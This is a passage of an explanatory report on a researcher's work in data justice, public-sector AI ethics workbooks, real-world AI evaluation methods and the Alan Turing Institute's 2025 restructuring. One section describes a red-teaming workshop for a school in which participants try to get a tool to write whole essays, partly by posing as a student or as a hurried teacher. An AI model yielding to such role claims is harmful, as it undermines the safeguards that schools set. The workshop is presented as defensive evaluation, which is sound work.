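Research on data justice emerged from 2014 as an attempt to go beyond the focus of data ethics on privacy, security and technical solutions. In 2017, Linnet Taylor defined data justice as fairness in how people become visible through their digital data, how the data represent them, and how others treat them as a result. A system that keeps everyone's data secure could still fail by this standard, for example if it left some people out.

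Leslie, Katell and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, reviewed data justice research under seven themes, from the geopolitics of data to Indigenous data sovereignty. They credit this research with drawing attention to power, but argue that it relied too heavily on Western ideas and paid too little attention to older causes of injustice, such as colonialism. They propose looking beyond the world's centres of wealth and power, studying the history behind present injustices, and treating the experience of affected people as expertise. They acknowledge the risk in leading this work from a mostly Western academic setting, and worked with 12 organisations in Africa, Asia, the Americas and Oceania to reduce it.

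The team also proposed six "pillars" of data justice: power, equity, access, identity, participation and knowledge. It uses them to prompt questions about particular cases rather than to define data justice, because it thinks the term's meaning depends on context.

Briggs is the second of ten authors on *Data Justice Stories* (Leslie, Briggs et al., 2022), the project's collection of cases. Leslie, Briggs and colleagues divide the cases into examples of harm and of people working for change. They argue that activists were practising data justice long before academics named it. The Digital Empowerment Foundation, for instance, had worked on digital literacy with communities in India since 2002.

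One of the harmful cases is Bhoomi, a digital land registry in the Indian state of Karnataka. The government developed it for taxation, then opened the records to the public online and at internet kiosks. Property developers reportedly use it extensively. Critics argue that it has hurt Dalits, the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste hierarchy. Many Dalits have longstanding land claims that official records omit but other evidence supports.

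Suppose a family has lived on a plot for generations and its neighbours can confirm this. The database has a place for a registered owner but no easy way to record the neighbours' knowledge. When a developer looks up the plot, the family's claim is missing, and officials can dismiss it more easily. The collection lists five pillars for Bhoomi without applying them one by one. They could apply like this:

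| Pillar | Question | Bhoomi |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Who controls the data and gains from it? | The state decides what to record, and developers use the results |
| Equity | Does the project continue an older injustice? | Gaps in the official records carry over into the database |
| Access | Who can use the data in practice? | Anyone may look, but people with computer skills benefit most |
| Identity | Do the categories fit the people? | A family with a customary claim does not count as an owner |
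| Knowledge | Whose knowledge counts? | Official documents count for more than local memory |

Leslie and colleagues report mass evictions of Dalits and others from urban slums that were attractive for redevelopment, and write that the registry made it harder to present competing claims. Their account does not establish that the registry caused the evictions, and it gives no figures for how many people lost their homes. But the case shows why opening up data can increase inequality, since more accurate copies of the official records would not have helped a family whose claim was never in them.

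The third output, *Data Justice in Practice* (Leslie, Katell and colleagues, 2022), is a guide meant to help developers notice such problems early. It combines questions about the pillars with the SAFE-D goals and engagement process from the Council of Europe proposal, and covers a project from planning to use. Leslie and colleagues want teams to consider equity, including whether to go ahead at all, before collecting any data. Before the records went online in Karnataka, for example, a team might have asked whether Dalits could register their claims. Leslie and colleagues also warn against describing a disadvantaged group only by its problems, and recommend working towards goals the community has set.

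The guide leaves much more to its users' judgement than the Council of Europe proposal, because its questions have no scores or automatic instructions. This suits data justice, whose meaning varies from place to place, but it gives developers no clear point at which to stop a project. The research team published the guide as a consultation draft and drew on the 12 partners' assessments of its pillars and questions. The partners came mainly from advocacy and research, so their feedback is a better test of whether the guide addresses the right injustices than of whether a software team could use it.

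## Public-sector workbooks, AI evaluation and current role, 2024 to 2026

While the research on children's rights was under way, the Turing team was rewriting its 2019 guide for civil servants. The UK's 2021 National AI Strategy had recommended an update, and the rewrite became a series of eight workbooks called AI Ethics and Governance in Practice.

### The workbook series

*AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón et al., 2023) introduces the series of public-sector workbooks. The other workbooks cover data stewardship, safety, explainability, fairness, accountability and, in two parts, sustainability. Each uses cases from one area of public work, such as policing for data stewardship and transport for safety. Briggs is the third author, after Leslie and Rincón, of at least four workbooks: the introduction, the fairness workbook and both sustainability workbooks.

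The team wrote the workbooks for training sessions inside public bodies. A civil servant acting as an "AI Ethics Champion" uses an edition with facilitator notes to lead colleagues through group exercises. Participants read the key concepts beforehand, then apply them to a case.

The process-based governance framework from the 2019 guide connects the series. Each action in it has a responsible person and a review date. For fairness, one action is to check for bias at every stage of the project and record how the team will deal with it.

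### Six kinds of fairness

People disagree about what fairness means, so in the Alan Turing Institute's fairness workbook, Leslie and his co-authors look for common ground in the equal moral status of all human beings, which also underlies discrimination law. The law covers harassment, direct discrimination and indirect discrimination, in which a rule that looks neutral disadvantages one group. They give the example of a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which excludes fluent applicants from other countries.

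They then separate six kinds of fairness, because bias can enter a project at many points. The hospital in this table is an invented example, in which a system chooses patients for early appointments at a specialist clinic:

| Kind of fairness | What the team checks | What could go wrong at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Whether the data represent the people affected | Patients who rarely see a doctor are missing from the records |
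| Application | Whether the purpose of the system is fair | The hospital uses the system to justify closing a clinic in a poor area |
| Model design and development | Whether the choice of target, inputs and tests disadvantages anyone | Past spending stands in for medical need, so patients who received too little care look healthy |
| Metric-based | Whether the results meet a chosen statistical standard | The system misses more ill patients in one group than in another |
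| System implementation | Whether staff use the results properly | Doctors trust a low ranking over a patient's symptoms |
| Ecosystem | Whether wider social and economic conditions are unfair | Research funding favours diseases of wealthier patients |

Metric-based fairness is the only kind that a team can reduce to a formula, and there are several formulas to choose from. Suppose the hospital tests its system on two groups of patients:

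| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 200 | 100 |
| Patients who are ill | 40 | 20 |
| Patients the system selects | 50 | 25 |
| Selected patients who are ill | 36 | 12 |
| Share of all patients selected | 25% | 25% |
| Share of ill patients selected | 90% | 60% |

One common measure, demographic parity, compares the share of all patients selected. The system passes, since it selects a quarter of each group. Another measure compares true positive rates:

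**True positive rate = ill patients selected ÷ all ill patients**

This gives 36 ÷ 40 = 90% for group A and 12 ÷ 20 = 60% for group B, so the system fails. An ill patient in group B is four times as likely as one in group A to miss out on an early appointment (40% against 10%).

The second measure is more useful for a clinic, which aims to find people who are ill. But if the hospital met this measure by lowering the cut-off for group B to find 18 of the group's 20 ill patients, it would probably select more healthy people too, and the shares selected would no longer match. Separate cut-offs could also raise a question of direct discrimination if the groups were ethnic. Participants therefore practise choosing a measure for a particular use, and the team explains its choice in a "fairness position statement".

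A system that passes the test can still cause harm once staff start using it. The workbook distinguishes three problems: staff may miss the system's mistakes because they rely on it too much, follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it, or ignore good advice because they distrust it. Briggs later returned to the first problem, over-reliance, in her work on evaluation.

### The stakeholder impact assessment

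The two sustainability workbooks cover a project's lasting effects on people, society and the environment. The first is about engagement, and its method closely resembles that of the Council of Europe proposal. The second explains how to carry out a stakeholder impact assessment, a structured discussion of possible harms and benefits that the team records and repeats.

If a council wants an AI system to identify sites for new housing, its team makes the first assessment while planning the project. The team and residents ask what the system is meant to achieve, whether "suitable site" is a reasonable definition of the goal, and how the results could affect people's well-being, independence and relationships. Residents might want more homes but also fear losing the only park nearby. The team and residents weigh these values and consider whether the project should go ahead.

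The team does the second assessment after training and testing the model, when it can compare its early expectations with actual results. It might find that the model keeps choosing land in one poor district because land there is cheap, which nobody had foreseen. The team then changes the system or its plans for using it.

After the council starts using the system, the team reassesses it at agreed intervals, because conditions may have changed even if the software has not. For example, officials may have begun to treat the suggested sites as decisions, or new homes may have altered the traffic the model relied on.

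Repeating the assessment lets a team observe effects that a single early review can only predict. But the answers are harder to act on than at the planning stage, because by the third assessment the council has paid for the system and perhaps sold the land.

### How far have public bodies used the series?

The Equality and Human Rights Commission helped test the activities in the introductory workbook, and the Information Commissioner's Office helped test those in the fairness workbook. Their involvement was useful because the two regulators enforce much of the law that the workbooks cover. The workbooks don't report how many civil servants have completed the training or whether any project changed as a result. Briggs's next area of work was AI evaluation, and a 2025 paper she co-wrote on it draws on the engagement process in the sustainability workbooks.

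### The case for testing AI in use

That paper, *Reality Check* (May 2025), came from a group led by Reva Schwartz, who now directs the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME) at Virginia State University. Most tests of AI give a model a fixed question and score a single answer. Schwartz, Briggs and their co-authors accept that these tests can detect first-order problems, such as a false or offensive answer, but argue that the tests miss second-order effects, the consequences of people using AI outputs over time.

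Two chatbots might, for instance, score equally well on a grammar test but could affect learning very differently if students ask one for explanations and copy answers from the other. The scores would not reflect this difference because the test does not involve students.

The group recommends two further methods, field testing and red teaming. In field testing, hundreds or thousands of people use a system over several sessions, and researchers record what they do with it. It is hard for a developer to train a model on this kind of test in advance, because nobody can predict what thousands of people will type. In red teaming, people deliberately try to make the system fail. The group also wants shared testing centres, since few organisations could run such studies alone.

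*Reality Check* is a position paper that argues from earlier research and does not report a new trial. It concedes that feedback from thousands of people would not automatically reveal an effect on democracy or employment. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) reach a similar view of current testing from a legal perspective in *The Law of Evaluation*. They write that static benchmarks and short-term tests reveal little about performance in practice, and they call for continuing evaluation.

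Benchmarks still have advantages. They put every model through the same test, so a difference in scores is easier to attribute to the models rather than to the people using them. They are cheap enough to repeat for each new version, and developers can use them to find a dangerous fault before the public is exposed to it. By the time a six-month field trial ends, the developer may have already replaced the model. Benchmarks also need not be static, since they can include long tasks with many steps or conversations with simulated users.

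Even a long automated test can't show how a real student's habits change, so the criticism holds for second-order effects. But that isn't a reason for organisations to rely less on benchmarks for what they measure well. This is consistent with Virginia State University's *FRAME* page, which describes FRAME's methods as a complement to capability benchmarks and safety tests.

### CIRCLE

The group's next paper, *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026), turned the argument into a procedure with six stages, whose initials form the name. Briggs is the third of 15 authors.

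| Stage | What the evaluators do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Contextualize | Ask the people involved what matters to them, and define it precisely | Context brief |
| Identify | Choose the tests, the participants and the evidence to collect | Evaluation design plan |
| Represent | Run trials with a varied group of people, alongside automated tests | Evaluation execution plan |
| Compare | Score what happened and relate it to the original concerns | Findings synthesis report |
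| Learn | Discuss the findings with the people who must act on them | Stakeholder insights brief |
| Extend | Monitor the system in use, and revise the earlier stages | Continuous monitoring |

The first stage produces what social scientists call a construct, an idea that researchers can't observe directly but can define and measure through its signs. Schwartz and colleagues use the example of a school where people worry that teachers and students will let a chatbot think for them. The evaluators turn this worry into the construct of over-reliance, then look for behaviour that would indicate it, such as a teacher handing out an AI-written quiz without checking it.

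The procedure covers secondary effects, which appear fairly soon, such as a teacher no longer checking quizzes, and tertiary effects, which build up over a longer period, such as changes in what students learn. CIRCLE also includes people who don't use AI, because a chatbot may change a classroom for them too. For the last stage, Schwartz and colleagues recommend collecting as little personal data as possible so that monitoring doesn't become surveillance.

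### Briggs's design for a school

Briggs is the first author of a companion paper on the second stage, written with Westling and Skeadas. *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* sets out tests of two imaginary tools for an American high school. One writes English quizzes for students aged 14 to 16, and the other helps science teachers produce and mark materials.

In one field test, students take a grammar quiz that the AI tool marks, and evaluators look for correct answers that the tool marks wrong. A student who questions such a mark is using independent judgement, while one who routinely accepts them may be relying on the tool too much. Evaluators record each behaviour as a yes or no, which lets them combine results from many classrooms.

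The red-teaming exercise is a one-day workshop for teachers, students, administrators and IT staff. Participants try to get the tool to write a complete essay, and note which requests work and whether it ever requires an outline first. They also compare how it responds to someone claiming to be a student and to someone claiming to be a teacher in a hurry. The school can then decide whether to use the tool, add safeguards or reject it.

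The quiz exercise is much more specific than the general call for field testing in *Reality Check*, and a school could plausibly carry it out. However, a high acceptance rate would not by itself show over-reliance on AI. Suppose the tool marks one correct answer as wrong for each of 60 students, and 42 of them (70%) accept the mark. If 39 of another 60 students (65%) accepted the same mistake from a teacher, most of the deference would have little to do with AI. Schwartz and colleagues recommend comparison groups for this reason, but Briggs and colleagues do not include one in the exercise.

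The proposed activities are also short. Briggs and colleagues suggest starting with 10 to 15 minutes for each, and allow evaluators to reset the tool between tasks so that earlier prompts do not affect later ones. Resetting makes the tasks easier to compare, but it removes much of the build-up over time that distinguishes second-order effects. *Reality Check* had called for sessions over days or weeks. The red-teaming workshop has a similar limit, because it can show that a tool will write a student's essay but not that students will learn less.

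CIRCLE aims to let each community define what matters locally and to produce results that organisations can compare across sites, but these aims conflict. If one school counts any unchecked answer as over-reliance and another counts only repeated copying, their figures can't be compared. Schwartz and colleagues suggest shared libraries of constructs, which would help, but schools that use more standard definitions would set fewer of their own.

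Both papers rely on hypothetical cases and report no trial results. Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is slower and more expensive than automated testing and that many individual teams may be unable to carry it out. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes how FRAME is meant to address this through a central "testing sandbox" in which large remote panels try out commercial AI systems. The strongest evidence for CIRCLE would be a trial in which it predicted a problem that benchmarks missed and that later appeared in use.

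### The Turing's change of direction

The Turing was shifting away from the kind of work Briggs had done there as she moved into evaluation. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the UK's science and technology secretary, demanded that the institute focus on defence, security and sovereign AI (AI capability under national control), according to The Stack. The institute had already begun to reorganise, and decided to close, complete or spin out a "significant" number of projects. Staff alleged that Kyle had threatened to withdraw the institute's funding, according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her departure on 4 September.

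The Public Policy Programme was especially vulnerable. Both co-directors had recently left when a House of Lords question, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), raised its possible closure. Times Higher Education's *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics* (2025) reported that, at a staff meeting after Innes's announcement, the institute's leaders allegedly told employees that ministers were not interested in digital society and policy. It also quoted the Liberal Democrat peer Timothy Clement-Jones, who wanted the Turing to advise the government on ethical regulation and called the near-exclusive focus on defence a "perversion" of its original mission. The government replied that ministers should be expected to have some say in the future of an institute so dependent on public money.

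In October 2025 the Turing launched a programme centred on defence, national security, health and the environment, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*, from its main public funder, UKRI, praised the institute's science but found its strategic alignment and value for money "not yet satisfactory". The reviewers recommended narrowing the focus to a single mission with national resilience, security and defence at its core. They also wanted the institute to bring back external scientific advice, according to Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory’*. By 30 November 2026 a midterm review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’*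 (2026).

The fate of the ethics work is less clear. An October 2026 job notice in the Alan Turing Institute's *Vacancy Search Results* lists the mission areas as environment, sustainability, defence and national security, and fundamental research in AI. Ethics and public policy are not among them. Some ethics research may continue within other programmes, but it is no longer a stated priority.

### Briggs's latest known post

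*Reality Check* listed Briggs at the Turing in May 2025. By 2026 she was working independently. CIRCLE lists her as an "Independent Researcher", and the paper on schools gives her affiliation as "Morgan Briggs Consulting", in London. Bournemouth University's record of the schools paper lists Westling, Briggs and Skeadas as authors and dates the conference to 9 June 2026. Schwartz and colleagues published CIRCLE in conference proceedings on 3 September.

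Briggs seems to have left the Turing during or shortly after its restructuring, but none of the papers gives an exact date or a reason. Her known talks, including her session at the Scottish AI Summit, date from 2023 and concern children's rights. Her evaluation papers focus on the effects of everyday use and provide little evidence of her views on catastrophic risks from AI. Her last dated affiliations are the consultancy and independent research, and her post at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.
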